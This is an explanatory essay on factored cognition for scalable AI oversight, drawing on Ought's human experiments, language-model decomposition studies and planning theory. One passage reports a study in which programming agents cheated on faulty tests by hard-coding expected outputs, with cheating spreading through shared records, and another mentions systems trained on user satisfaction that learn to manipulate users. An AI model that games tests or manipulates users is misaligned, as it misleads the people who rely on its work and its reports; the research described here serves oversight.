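# What planning and automated proof teach about factored cognition

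## Factored cognition and what a good split must do

Factored cognition is the proposal to do hard thinking by splitting it into small tasks that workers, either people or language models, can finish quickly without seeing the whole. A worker either answers a question or passes sub-questions to other workers and combines their answers. Those workers may do the same, so one question can grow into a tree. Ought, a non-profit research organisation, made the idea its main project in 2018. Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes it as breaking reasoning down into "many small and mostly independent tasks".

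Ought introduces factored cognition with a thought experiment. A person has 15 minutes and a computer to answer a question, and may hand up to 100 tasks to copies of themselves. Each copy also gets 15 minutes, but the copies run so fast that their answers arrive immediately. If every copy can call on 100 further copies, two levels of helpers work about 2,500 hours in total, which is more than a working year, though no copy thinks for more than 15 minutes. The open question is what all this work could and could not accomplish.

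In Ought's *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a worker who has to find 351 × 5019 passes on easier products such as 300 × 5019. A second helper can find 51 × 5019, and the worker then adds the results, 1,505,700 and 255,969. A worker who must summarise a book gets a pointer to it, opens a few sentences and passes on the rest unopened. With pointers, the scheme can in principle run any algorithm, so if it fails at a task, the likely reason is that people with 15 minutes each could not work out the right small steps.

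Since the 1970s, researchers have made similar attempts to split problems into parts, and reported the results, in two older fields, automated planning (programs that work out sequences of actions) and automated theorem proving (programs that look for mathematical proofs).

### Why people propose it for overseeing AI

Developers train AI systems on some signal of how good an answer is, and people can supply that signal only for answers they are able to judge. Scalable oversight is the problem of supplying it for systems whose work is too large or too difficult to judge directly. Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, give the example of a language model that must decide, from hundreds of pages of records, which laws a company has broken. The output is one yes or no per law. An expert could check it by reading everything, which is a great deal of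 expert time for one training example. Under factored cognition one worker might establish whether a certain contract contains a certain clause, another what the statute requires of such clauses, and a third whether the two conflict. If someone can judge each small step, people might still check work that is too large for any one of them. (Debate, in which two AI systems argue for different answers before a judge, has the same aim, but it rests on the assumption that one of the two is truthful.)

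Without such a method, developers tend to fall back on a proxy. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) gives the example of user satisfaction, which may track long-term benefit to society quite well until a system trained to maximise it learns to keep up false appearances or manipulate users. In a 2022 tutorial, Ought contrasted supervising outcomes with supervising the process of reasoning, and presented factored cognition as a precondition for the latter.

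Iterated amplification, which Paul Christiano proposed, turns the tree of workers into a training method. A person receives a question, writes sub-questions for several copies of an AI system, reads their answers and composes a final answer. The developers then train the system to predict the team's final answers directly, put the improved system back into the team, and repeat. At the start the system answers at random and the person does everything alone. Later it can answer simple questions, which helps the person answer slightly harder ones, so the team stays a little ahead of the system that is learning from it. As Christiano and colleagues acknowledge, the trained system may reach its answers in a totally different way from the steps the person used. The small steps are therefore a reason to trust the training data, but a much weaker reason to trust the finished system's reasoning. *Inference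 Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) describes the method as a plausible route to much stronger language models, but *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) still listed it among the oversight techniques that nobody had evaluated on realistic tasks.

Christiano also described an ideal that such training might approximate. In his post *Humans consulting HCH*, Hugh can put questions to a machine that answers exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. Hugh consults a copy of himself, who consults another copy, and so on without end. HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH". Level 0 is Hugh alone, level n + 1 is Hugh with access to level n, and HCH is the limit of their answers as n grows. In a version that uses machine learning, each level needs its own round of training, so the limit itself is out of reach. Ought gets the same object by removing the cap on the number of calls from its tree of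 15-minute workers. A tree run in practice needs the cap, and each worker in it passes on part of a fixed budget with every sub-question. Christiano offered HCH as the best precise account he had of a person's enlightened judgement, and said he did not know whether practical versions would be as capable as the learning algorithms inside them.

### Four questions about a split

A split is a set of subtasks and a rule for combining their results. Judging a split involves four separate but easily confused questions: whether correct parts guarantee a correct whole, whether the parts are easier than the whole, whether workers can do each part without seeing the others, and who finds the split.

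Suppose two friends want a weekend away on fixed dates for at most 1,000 euros. One helper looks for transport and another for a room. The cheapest fares come to 450 euros and the cheapest room to 500, so the trip is possible, with 50 euros to spare.

If the friends tell both helpers only to stay under 1,000 euros, each has an easy job and can do it without the other. One comes back with flights for 700 and the other with a hotel for 600. Both have done what the friends asked, but the trip costs 1,300. A split is sound if correct results for all the parts guarantee a correct result for the whole, so this split is not sound.

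Fixed allowances solve that problem. With 400 euros for transport and 600 for the room, any two correct results add up to at most 1,000, and the helpers can still work separately. But no fare under 400 exists, so the transport helper will never finish, even though the trip is possible. The split is sound but not useful, because a useful split has parts that are easier than the whole and that someone can complete.

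The friends could also book transport first and tell the second helper how much is left. This split is also sound, but it creates a dependency, which is something one part needs from another. Here the dependency is a result, but it can also be a shared unknown, a resource, an order or a definition. A transport helper who knows nothing about room prices may pick a pleasant flight for 560 euros, which leaves 440 for a room that costs at least 500, and somebody has to undo the booking.

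Allowances of 475 and 525 euros would pass all these tests. But whoever chooses those numbers has to know roughly what both fares and rooms cost, and finding that out was most of the work the friends wanted to hand over.

For the tasks that motivate AI oversight, soundness is so far mostly a hope. In *Superalignment with Dynamic Human Values*, Mai, Kaczér and colleagues (2025) hypothesize "part-to-complete generalization", meaning that if the solutions to the subtasks are aligned with what people want, the complete solution will be too. They call for measuring whether this holds. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) describe a case where something like this fails. Ten research papers each provide evidence that a new AI system is not covertly pursuing a hidden objective. A reviewer who treats the findings as independent will conclude that the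 risk is low. But if all ten rest on the same doubtful assumption about how such systems work, the risk is much higher, even though each paper may be correct within its stated uncertainty. Bowkis and colleagues argue that existing oversight methods have no satisfactory way to recombine answers that are uncertain and correlated. Even a sound split can fail if its parts are unreliable. If an answer needs 100 parts and each is right 99% of the time, with independent errors, all of them are right only about 37% of the time.

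A useful split produces easier subtasks, which can mean easier to do or easier to judge. Oversight depends on how easy they are to judge. Some subtasks will remain hard to judge, such as how much an experiment reveals about a system that hasn't been deployed yet. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting still helps if each subtask is easier to judge correctly than the main task, but they consider how often this happens in alignment research an open question. On doing the work, Christiano and colleagues say that a team of ten copies of a system gives a useful training signal even if it performs only 10% better than one copy. Their main example compares two designs for a public transit system, with subtasks on usefulness, cost and possible risks. These subtasks are fairly easy to divide further, but someone must then combine the answers by weighing a cheaper system against a more reliable one.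 That requires value judgements, which may be as contentious as the original question.

It is hard to split a problem into independent parts when those parts interact. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) splits the defence of a computer network into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. Whoever studies the interaction needs the other two results. If most of the danger lies in the interaction, the split isolates the hard part without making it much smaller. Ought also worries that in large trees, every worker may act sensibly on what they can see while the computation as a whole goes wrong, with nobody able to notice. Christiano and colleagues concede that solving an interesting problem in separate pieces can be much less efficient than considering it whole. They answer that the trained system need not work in pieces,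 since only its training data comes from the split.

In the experiments of Christiano and colleagues, a hand-coded algorithm rather than a person produced the sub-questions. They used five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network. The system learned almost as fast as one trained on the true answers, and needed between 6,000 and 24,000 calls to the splitting algorithm per task, where ordinary training took tens of millions of examples. This is decent evidence that the training loop works when good splits are available but, as the paper acknowledges, no evidence that people can split interesting real tasks. They expected learning to split to take fewer resources than learning the task on realistic problems too, since they reasoned that splitting a task is strictly easier than solving it unaided. The example of the friends' allowances is a reason for some caution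 here, because a split that is easy to write down may have parts that no one can finish.

For language models, *Test-time Scaling of LLMs* (2025) distinguishes splits that human designers fix in advance from splits that a model helps to make. Fixed splits suit tasks with a well-known procedure, such as designing, writing, reviewing and testing software, but designers cannot adapt them to each new input. Mai's group has since begun to train a model to do the splitting. In the project *Scalable Oversight by Learning to Decompose Tasks*, the group rewards the model for correct final answers after recombination, while keeping each subtask within the ability of a weaker model. This reward requires someone who can already tell whether the final answer is correct, so the method applies most directly to tasks where oversight is least needed.

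### Goals, search and proof

Planning and theorem proving have a more exact vocabulary for much of this. A goal is a description of the state of the world someone wants to reach or, in theorem proving, a statement to prove. A subgoal is a state or statement to establish on the way to the goal. A lemma is an intermediate statement that someone proves separately and can then reuse, including in proofs of other theorems. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the present state to the goal.

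Programs find plans and proofs by search, which means they try sequences of steps until one reaches the goal. The number of options at each step is called the branching factor. Splitting a problem is appealing largely because it leaves fewer sequences to try. With 10 options at every step, there are 10^12 sequences of 12 steps. If someone knows two intermediate states that a solution passes through, three searches of four steps each cover at most 3 × 10^4 = 30,000 sequences. With branching factor b and a solution of d steps, splitting into k equal parts reduces the count from b^d to k × b^(d/k). This reduction holds only if the intermediate states are well chosen and work on one part does not spoil another.

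Robin Milner, a British computer scientist, defined a tactic in a way that exactly matches a sound split. Gheorghiu and Pym (2023), in *Proof-theoretic Semantics and Tactical Proof*, explain the definition with Alice and Bob, who want to meet before noon on Saturday. The goal reduces to two subgoals, that Alice reaches the clock at Waterloo Station before noon and that Bob does too. The split also needs a procedure for turning the two arrivals into a meeting, which here is waiting. In general, a tactic takes a goal G to a list of subgoals G1, …, Gn and a procedure P. The tactic is valid if, whenever events E1, …, En achieve the subgoals, applying P to those events yields an event that achieves G.

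A split can be valid even if nobody can achieve its subgoals. Gheorghiu and Pym note that working backwards from a conclusion produces many reductions that nobody can continue into a proof. An extreme case is replacing a goal with the subgoal of proving a contradiction. This step is valid in standard logic, where everything follows from a contradiction, but the contradiction cannot be proved from consistent assumptions.

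A proof assistant is a program, such as Lean, Isabelle or Rocq, that checks every step of a formal proof. Many follow the design of LCF, which Milner's group built at Edinburgh in the 1970s and which Gordon (2015) describes in *Tactics for mechanized reasoning*. The user works backwards from the goal by applying tactics, each of which reduces a goal to subgoals and supplies a procedure for deriving the goal from them. In Isabelle, according to *Theory Tactic*, the current subgoals always together imply the main goal. Once the user has solved all the subgoals, the program runs the procedures forwards to construct the theorem. LCF has a special data type for theorems, and users can create a theorem only by applying the logic's inference rules to axioms or earlier theorems. An invalid tactic can therefore waste users' time, but it cannot give them a theorem that lacks a proof. The assistant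 offers no comparable protection against unprovable subgoals or a formal statement that fails to capture what its author meant.

Planning and theorem proving are good evidence about factored cognition because success in them is exactly defined. When a split fails, one can usually tell whether the parts did not combine into a solution, could not be completed, or interfered with each other. The evidence is limited because most tasks that people want to oversee, such as judging a transit plan or the safety of an AI system, have no exact definition of success. Combining the parts of those tasks therefore requires another judgement, which may be wrong.

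## People and language models solving tasks in pieces

Between 2018 and 2020, Ought tried factored cognition with human workers on reading comprehension questions, programming puzzles and arguments about reviews. The experiments were exploratory, so their failures are often more informative than their scores.

### Ought's experiments with people

In late 2018 Ought ran seven one-hour online sessions on Mosaic, a web app for splitting questions into trees. Each session had 7 to 10 participants, and most sessions used reading-comprehension questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Participants saw one question at a time and usually had 90 seconds to answer it or write sub-questions for someone else. Questions that take one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one to two hours, so participants finished only a few of those they started.

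Ought concluded that short time limits made people frantic, and that limiting how much they could read and write would be better, for example to 400 characters per question. It also added "oracles", participants with full background knowledge and unlimited time, who answered the sub-questions that would reveal least about whether splitting works. Oracles saved time, but a session that uses them no longer measures how much work a whole tree takes. Ought tentatively judged that factored cognition seemed "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard", and that the sessions had probably not reached the hardest part of the problem.

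A second app, Relay, did not use a tree. Participants worked on puzzles from Project Euler, a website whose problems require both some mathematics and a working program. Each person had ten minutes with a shared document and a code editor, then left both to the next person. According to Ought, 98 people signed up and made 281 attempts on 40 problems, of which they solved four. Each problem received an average of about seven attempts, or 70 minutes, while a participant working alone would have needed 20 to 90 minutes. Some participants could not have solved the puzzles alone. The result therefore probably reflects too little time and uneven skill as well as the drawbacks of splitting the work.

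The handovers are more informative than the score. Players' notes recorded what they had tried but often gave no clear next step. One player sometimes spent the whole ten minutes reading a ten-page document. The same player made the most progress when an earlier player had left a task that didn't require understanding the puzzle, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers. In the longest relay, which had 41 players, a single wrong line of code survived to the end. Finding it required understanding both the problem and the program, which nobody could do in ten minutes.

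In 2019 the organisation switched from asking people to produce answers in pieces to asking them to evaluate experts' answers in pieces, which is closer to what oversight needs. A typical question was what a music critic thought of an album. The judge could read at most 650 characters, far less than the whole review. Two experts who had read all of it offered rival answers, one honest and one meant to mislead. The judge could ask them up to six questions, and each question started a new round in which another judge chose between two expert answers.

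Ought (2020) reported one experiment on evaluation in detail. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was either very likely true or very likely false. The expert then built an argument for the claim out of sub-claims and quotations, and a second expert added quotations that counted against each step. Each judge saw a single step, without the review or the rest of the argument, and estimated how likely that step was to hold. A claim passed only if every step did. The experiment covered 49 claims and collected 2,722 judgements. The longest version of each argument averaged about four steps.

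Judges who saw only the claims did no better than chance. With the full arguments and the best settings, the procedure accepted 10 of the 24 true claims and only 1 of the 25 false ones. It classified 69% of claims correctly, while calling every claim false would have scored 51%. But Ought chose those settings after seeing the results. They took roughly the lowest estimate any judge gave for a step and passed the step if that estimate exceeded 23%. With a rule that took the 25th percentile of the estimates and required it to exceed 50%, accuracy fell to 59%. The settings mattered so much because judges disagreed widely about the same steps, even in arguments of one to five steps. Ought also couldn't tell whether arguments with sub-claims worked better than arguments with quotations alone.

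One false claim was that a film features a group of high-school activists. In the supporting quotations, the critic called the activists "rich kids" and "brats", meaning immature adults. A judge who saw only those words could reasonably think the claim likely. The evidence against it was scattered over a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and the second expert could not fit it into a quotation of about 200 characters. The split was not sound, because a reasonable judgement about the part produced a wrong result for the whole. Under the less convenient rule, nine false claims passed. In eight of them, judges had overlooked that some piece of the claim had no evidence behind it, which is hard to notice when one sees only a small part of the material.

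### Would models do better than people?

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thinks that nobody who has worked in a company should find such results surprising. Most employees try to help, but large organisations still work badly because it is hard for people to specify what they need from others and to fit their work together. In his experience, for example, a product designer who can program does much better than a designer who cannot program working with an engineer. He grants that production lines and competitive markets split some problems very well. But aligning AI this way would mean splitting many subproblems, and a single one that people cannot split might ruin the plan.

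Wentworth also describes a failure that requires no bad intentions. In a huge tree, some workers will occasionally ignore their question and send up an urgent or persuasive message instead. Workers above them pass on whatever they find convincing, so the messages that reach the top will be the ones that spread most easily, whether or not they are true.

Steven Byrnes, who also works on alignment, doubts that workers can hand over their understanding. He thinks of understanding as many small routines that are mostly idle until a situation triggers one of them. Someone who saw an idea fail last week is useful in a meeting because they can say so when a colleague proposes it. In factored cognition, a worker presents a report and leaves, so they aren't there to give that warning. Engineering projects offer some support for this view, since the best solution to a problem with a laser may be a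 different algorithm, which people who know only about lasers are unlikely to think of.

Defenders reply that the experiments tested very small trees with inexperienced people. A hundred rounds of iterated amplification with two sub-questions per worker would approximate a tree of about 2^100 workers, which might be able to use strategies that no human organisation can. One defender had predicted before the relay that a hard puzzle would take it more than 50 times as long as one person working alone, so slow progress there does not favour the critics' view. Defenders also doubt that failure with people carries over to models. Copies of a single model have no competing career interests, and developers who find a good way of dividing work can give it to every copy at once, whereas an organisation must train each employee.

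The argument about training has some support in the experiments, since Relay players needed several attempts to learn to set things up for the next person. The argument about size is weaker, because organisations tend to work worse as they grow and nobody has shown that this trend reverses. Neither argument addresses the mistake with the film reviews, because a perfectly cooperative copy of a model would have received the same two misleading quotations and could reasonably have made it too.

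### Answering sub-questions in separate contexts

Early work with language models suggested that limiting a model's context, the text it can see as it writes, has a benefit as well as a drawback. *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning* (Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) compared three ways of answering a question with a model from the Claude 1.3 generation. With chain of thought, the model reasons step by step and then answers. With chain-of-thought decomposition, it writes and answers sub-questions in one continuous text. With factored decomposition, it answers each sub-question in a fresh context that does not contain the original question. To decide whether Scooby-Doo would fit in a kangaroo's pouch with this last method, for example, the model answers a question about the size of a Great Dane in one context and a question about the size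 of a pouch in another.

On 1,200 multiple-choice questions, accuracy was 86.0% with chain of thought, 85.6% with chain-of-thought decomposition and 81.8% with factored decomposition. Writing sub-questions therefore lowered accuracy by only 0.4 percentage points, while answering them in isolation lowered it by another 3.8.

The researchers also measured faithfulness, meaning how well the written reasoning reflects what actually determines the answer. When they inserted mistakes into the reasoning, their measure of how often the final answer changed was 9.6 for chain of thought and 33.6 for factored decomposition. When they added misleading hints to the prompt, accuracy fell by 11.3 points with chain of thought and by 3.6 points with factored decomposition. A model can't follow a hint that isn't in its context. The models tested are long out of date, and these exact numbers probably do not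 carry over to current ones, but this mechanism does not depend on the model being weak.

Splitting a task may also be useful when it doesn't improve accuracy, because it can give a supervisor intermediate results to check or reassign. *OrchestraBench* (2026) gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 arithmetic problems with a natural three-step solution. The model always reached the right answer, whether or not it split the problem. It produced all the intermediate results when it split the problem, but only 37% of them were recoverable when it didn't. The problems were easy, so this is little evidence of whether models can split hard tasks.

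### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) reports the most striking success so far. The task was the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes, which planning researchers have long used to study abstraction. The player must move the whole stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for D disks has 2^D − 1 moves, so 20 disks need 1,048,575. In earlier tests, reasoning models that wrote out the whole solution could usually solve the puzzle with five or six disks but failed almost completely with more.

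Meyerson and colleagues used a separate call to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, for each move. Each call received the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy, and returned the next move and the new positions. Each step needed only a few lines of information from the steps before it.

They also added voting. For each step, the system draws answers from the model until one of them has k more votes than any other. Suppose that each answer is right with probability p, and that all wrong answers agree with each other, which is the worst case. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins by k, and swap every right vote for a wrong one and the reverse. The new sequence makes the wrong answer win, and its probability is ((1 − p)/p)^k times that of the original. The right answer therefore wins with probability

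1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k),

and the chance that all s steps are right is this number raised to the power s. With k = 1 there is no real vote, since the first answer wins, and the formula reduces to p^s. For the 20-disk puzzle it gives the following chances of a perfect solution.

| Required lead k | Each answer right 99% of the time | Each answer right 99.9% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no voting) | about 10^−4577 | about 10^−456 |
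| 2 | about 10^−46 | 35% |
| 3 | 34% | 99.9% |
| 4 | 98.9% | 99.9999% |

Without voting, even a model that errs once in a thousand steps has no realistic chance of solving the puzzle. Requiring an answer to lead by three votes makes success almost certain. Meyerson and colleagues used this threshold (k = 3), which took more than three million model calls, and the system completed the puzzle without an error.

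Voting also explains why they made the pieces so small. If each call handles m steps, the expected cost is approximately

c × s × k / (p^(m−1) × (2p − 1)),

where c is the price of one step. With one step per call, the required k grows only with the logarithm of s, so the total cost grows in proportion to s × ln s. With longer pieces, the cost rises exponentially in m, because two attempts at a long piece seldom agree on every step. If p is 99%, then apart from small changes in k, giving each call 100 steps multiplies the cost by about 2.7 and giving it 1,000 steps multiplies it by about 23,000.

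The experiment gives much less evidence about how to find a split. The prompt gave the model a rule, which was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise every other turn and otherwise make the only legal move that leaves that disk alone. Anyone who follows this rule will solve the puzzle without looking ahead. Meyerson and colleagues describe this as isolating execution from insight, and they leave open whether some important problems cannot feasibly be split this way. In a preliminary experiment, models proposed and voted on the splits themselves. That system multiplied five-digit numbers perfectly and six-digit numbers with about 95% accuracy. This is encouraging, but multiplication also has a procedure that appears many times in every model's training data.

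Voting also requires answers that a program can compare. If two calls return the same move and the same positions, they clearly agree. But two summaries of a film review may express the same view in different words, or different views in similar words, so someone has to judge whether they agree before counting the votes.

### When errors are not independent

The table assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake in one answer doesn't make a mistake in the next more likely. This seems roughly right for routine steps. *A model of errors in transformers* (2026) gave models an explicit algorithm for a disguised version of the Tower of Hanoi. Their accuracy fell as the task got longer, in a pattern consistent with small random errors accumulating, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in reasoning. Meyerson and colleagues ran GPT-4.1 mini twice on 10,000 sampled steps and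 found no step that it got wrong both times.

In the full run, though, the first two votes were both wrong on more steps than would be expected if errors were independent. One step needed 18 votes. In the wrong answers published for that step, the model took the wrong end of a list as the top of a peg, so it treated disk 14 as the top disk instead of disk 2. The researchers reduced such shared errors by discarding answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens (word fragments), since a rambling answer was often a sign of confusion.

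Voting only helps on steps where the right answer is the most likely one. Suppose that at one step the model gives a particular wrong answer 60% of the time. With k = 3 the right answer wins 23% of the time, and with k = 10 less than 2%. Extra votes make the system more likely to choose the model's usual answer, and if every step has to be right, one step like this is enough to make the whole task fail.

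Agents (models that carry out tasks with some autonomy) can also lose their independence by seeing each other's work. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems that included a faulty test, which correct code failed. An agent could pass the test only by cheating, for example by writing code that returned the expected output, and the instructions forbade this. Working alone, 7% of agents cheated. In teams that shared a record of past submissions, 94% of agents cheated once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, compared with 4% when it contained only honest work. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

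This kind of dependence makes voting ineffective. If three agents each cheat 7% of the time independently, cheats form a majority in about 1.4% of cases. If the second and third agents can see the first one's accepted work and respond to it at the rates Vaid found, that rises to about 7%, no better than using a single agent. A reviewer doesn't fully solve the problem either. An AI reviewer in the study approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing a cheat in the record, nearly always one labeled as rejected.

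The same study also found an advantage in keeping contexts apart, as factored cognition does. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then received a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record had been empty. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate was 39%. Short handovers therefore removed most of the bad example's effect, although they had also lost much useful information in the relay.

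Separating agents does not prevent errors whose cause they all share. A careless line in a prompt sent to every worker can produce the same error in many places at once. When Vaid told single agents with an empty record that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty record cheated. Models also vary a great deal. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat. The experiments covered only programming tasks, and in most of them the researcher planted the first cheat, so they do not show how often such cheating happens in ordinary use.

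### Splitting work at equal cost

A system of many calls usually reads and writes far more text than a single call, which may be the only reason it does better. Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, held constant the number of tokens that models could use for reasoning before they answered. They tested four models on questions that require several facts in succession. A planner split the question into ordered steps in one arrangement and into roughly independent subtasks in another. In both, a final call combined the results.

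With 1,000 reasoning tokens, a single call was right 41.8% of the time on average, compared with 37.9% for the ordered steps and 36.9% for the independent subtasks. With 10,000 tokens, the figures were 42.6%, 38.7% and 39.9%. The splits did better than the single call only at 100 tokens, where, according to Tran and Kiela, no system reasoned usefully. In many of the cases where only the single call succeeded, the chain of workers had drifted from the question or had found the right answer and then dropped it.

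Tran and Kiela explain the result with the data processing inequality, a theorem from information theory. A message that one worker writes for another is computed from what the first worker knows, so it can't contain more information about the answer than the first worker had. An ideal reader of the full context will therefore do at least as well as an ideal reader of the messages. Real models are not ideal readers, and their results depended on how the context was corrupted. When 30% of its tokens were replaced with random ones, the single call stayed ahead, but at 70% the ordered steps were clearly better. Adding irrelevant sentences narrowed the single call's lead without reversing it.

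Other published comparisons show a similar pattern. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026), in *PACE*, audited nine studies of systems in which several agents communicate. Such a system had beaten a single answer from one model in 123 comparisons. In 53 of these, the advantage vanished when the single model could answer several times and a fixed rule, such as a majority vote, picked the result. Many of these systems had agents with the same information debate each other, rather than split a task. Debate can't give such agents new information, although it may help them use what they have.

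*PACE* gives a small example of how badly splitting a task can work when agents do hold different information. Three workers each hold a random bit, 0 or 1, and the question is whether the sum is odd. All three bits together determine the answer, but any one or two of them give no information about it. A worker asked to pass on only what seems relevant would have no reason to pass on anything.

*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) brings these results together in a simple model. Long contexts make an agent less accurate, and every handover causes some loss. Splitting helps, for some size of piece, only if the total loss it avoids is greater than the loss from a handover. This fits the experiments fairly well. In the Tower of Hanoi, a handover is a few lines long, while a single call would have to write a million moves. The questions that Tran and Kiela used fit easily into one context, so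 there was little to gain from splitting them.

On practical tasks, the evidence is more mixed. *Do Multi-Agents Dream of Electric Screens?* (2026) describes a system that operates Android phones. Replacing its specialised agents with a single agent, while keeping nearly all its other mechanisms, lowered its success rate by 26.1 percentage points, more than removing any other component did. The comparison did not control for computation, so some of the gain from specialised agents may come from using more of it. *WybeCoder* (2026) compared two ways of writing programs together with proofs that they are correct, a task close to theorem proving. Splitting the proof into subgoals worked much better than using a single agent for Gemini 3, but worse for GPT-5 and two Claude 4.5 models. People could follow progress more easily with subgoals, because they could see which ones were still unproved.

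## Planning by abstraction: when an outline can be filled in

Planning by abstraction finds intermediate states that split one long search into several short ones. The planner first solves a simplified version of the problem to get an outline, then fills in the missing steps. Researchers have worked out how much search this saves when every outline can be filled in, and have estimated how much search it takes when some cannot.

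### Leaving out the details

In most planning programs, an action has preconditions, which must hold before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. In *Abstraction in Nonlinear Planning*, Yang, Tenenberg and Woods give the example of someone travelling from Toronto to a conference in Sydney. Flying requires the traveller to be at the airport, but most people ignore this precondition at first, choose their flights, and only then work out how to get to the airport.

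ABSTRIPS, a planner that Earl Sacerdoti described in 1973, turned this habit into a general method. It ranks every precondition by how critical it is. At the most abstract level, it finds a plan that satisfies the most critical preconditions and ignores the rest. One level down, it restores the next most critical ones. Some steps may now have unmet preconditions, so the planner inserts further actions before them. Each place where it may have to do this is a gap, which is a small planning problem of getting from the state after one step to a state in which the next step is possible. The planner repeats this at each level until it has restored every precondition.

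Suppose a robot has to reach another room, and the outline takes it through a door. When the planner restores the precondition that the door is open, it can usually add a step to open it. But if the door is locked and the robot has no key, the planner has to return to the abstract level and look for a different route, which is called backtracking across levels.

Any plan that works with all its preconditions also works when some are left out, so every real solution has an outline, or abstract plan. Splitting a problem into an outline and gaps is sound, because an outline with all its gaps correctly filled is a correct plan. But it may not be useful, because some outlines have gaps that can't be filled. A hierarchy (a sorting of the preconditions into levels) has the downward refinement property if, whenever a problem has a solution, the planner can fill in every outline for it. With this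 property, the planner never has to reconsider an outline.

ABSTRIPS chose its levels using a rough order of importance supplied by the user. The program checked whether a short plan could achieve each condition when all the more important ones held, and if so, it treated the condition as a detail. Bacchus and Yang, in *Downward Refinement and the Efficiency of Hierarchical Problem Solving*, point out two weaknesses in this check. It tests conditions one at a time, although an action may need several at once, and it accepts a short plan even if the plan undoes one of the more important conditions.

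### Subgoals that undo each other

The best-known example of such a conflict has three blocks. Block C sits on block A, and A and B are on the table. A robot arm can move one block at a time, if nothing is on top of it. The goal is a tower with A on B and B on C, which gives two subgoals.

If the arm starts with "A on B", it puts C on the table and A on B, but then it must take A off to put B on C. If it starts with "B on C", it needs only one move, but this leaves A at the bottom of a pile of three, and freeing A means taking B off C. Either way, the planner has to undo the first subgoal to achieve the second. It can avoid this by putting C on the table, then B on C, then A on B, which starts work on one subgoal, completes the other and returns to the first. This problem is called the Sussman anomaly, after Gerald Sussman, whose program HACKER began by assuming that subgoals were independent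 and then tried to repair the conflicts.

In *Macro-Operators*, Korf (1985) calls a set of subgoals serializable if the planner can achieve them in some order without ever undoing one it has already achieved. He argues that the trouble with the blocks comes from the choice of subgoals, not from the blocks themselves. If someone adds the subgoal "C on the table", the planner can build the tower from the bottom up without undoing anything. This repair is easy, but someone has to see that the missing subgoal matters.

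Every published method that Korf knew of for solving Rubik's Cube disturbs finished pieces, at least temporarily, to place the remaining ones. He also tested four plausible measures of progress, such as the number of correctly placed pieces, on a smaller cube with 3,674,160 positions. The average position was 8.76 moves from the solution. When he grouped positions by their score on each measure, nearly every group's average distance was within about 10% of that figure. Positions that scored as almost finished were, on average, slightly further from the solution than the rest, so a supervisor who counted completed subgoals would have learned almost nothing about how close the cube was to being solved.

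One can always invent subgoals that work in a fixed order, such as "reach a position one move closer to the solution", but Korf notes that checking whether a position satisfies such a subgoal requires an exhaustive search or an exhaustive table. His solution was to use macros as the steps instead of single moves. A macro is a fixed sequence of moves that may disturb finished pieces but restores them by the end and puts one more piece in place. With a table of macros, a program can complete the subgoals strictly in order. Building the table takes about as much search as solving a single position without it, so the table is worth building only if the program has many positions to solve.

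Many standard planning problems are easier than this. In *Width and Serialization of Classical Planning Problems*, Lipovetzky and Geffner show that many benchmark domains are provably easy when the goal is a single fact. They also use a simple search procedure to order the parts of a larger goal and achieve them one by one.

### From exponential to linear search

Knoblock (1991), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Problem Solving*, proved that abstraction can reduce search from exponential to linear in the length of the solution. For a plan of 81 steps with three options at each step, a direct search may have to consider 3^81 sequences, or about 4.4 × 10^38. With one level of abstraction, the planner finds an outline of nine steps and then fills nine gaps of nine steps each. This takes ten searches of 3^9 sequences, or 196,830 sequences in total.

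Adding more levels shrinks the search further. Suppose the planner starts with a one-step outline and each level triples the plan's length, from 1 step to 3, 9, 27 and finally 81. Filling each gap takes only three steps, so there are 3^3 = 27 possible sequences per gap. There are 1 + 3 + 9 + 27 = 40 gaps, so the whole search covers 1,080 sequences. A plan three times as long would need one more level and about three times the work.

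Montgomery and Durfee (1993), in *Search Reduction in Hierarchical Distributed Problem Solving*, list the assumptions behind this result:

- The number of levels grows with the logarithm of the solution's length.
- Each level makes the plan longer by the same factor.
- The subproblems are all the same size.
- The final plan is not disproportionately longer than one found without abstraction.
- The planner backtracks only within a subproblem, never across subproblems or levels.

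The first assumption matters because, with only one level of abstraction however long the plan is, a 6,561-step plan has 81 gaps of 81 steps, and each gap is as hard to fill as the original 81-step problem. The last assumption is the most demanding because it requires both the downward refinement property and gaps that do not affect each other. *A theory of abstraction for hierarchical planning* concedes that the assumptions would be difficult to guarantee in general.

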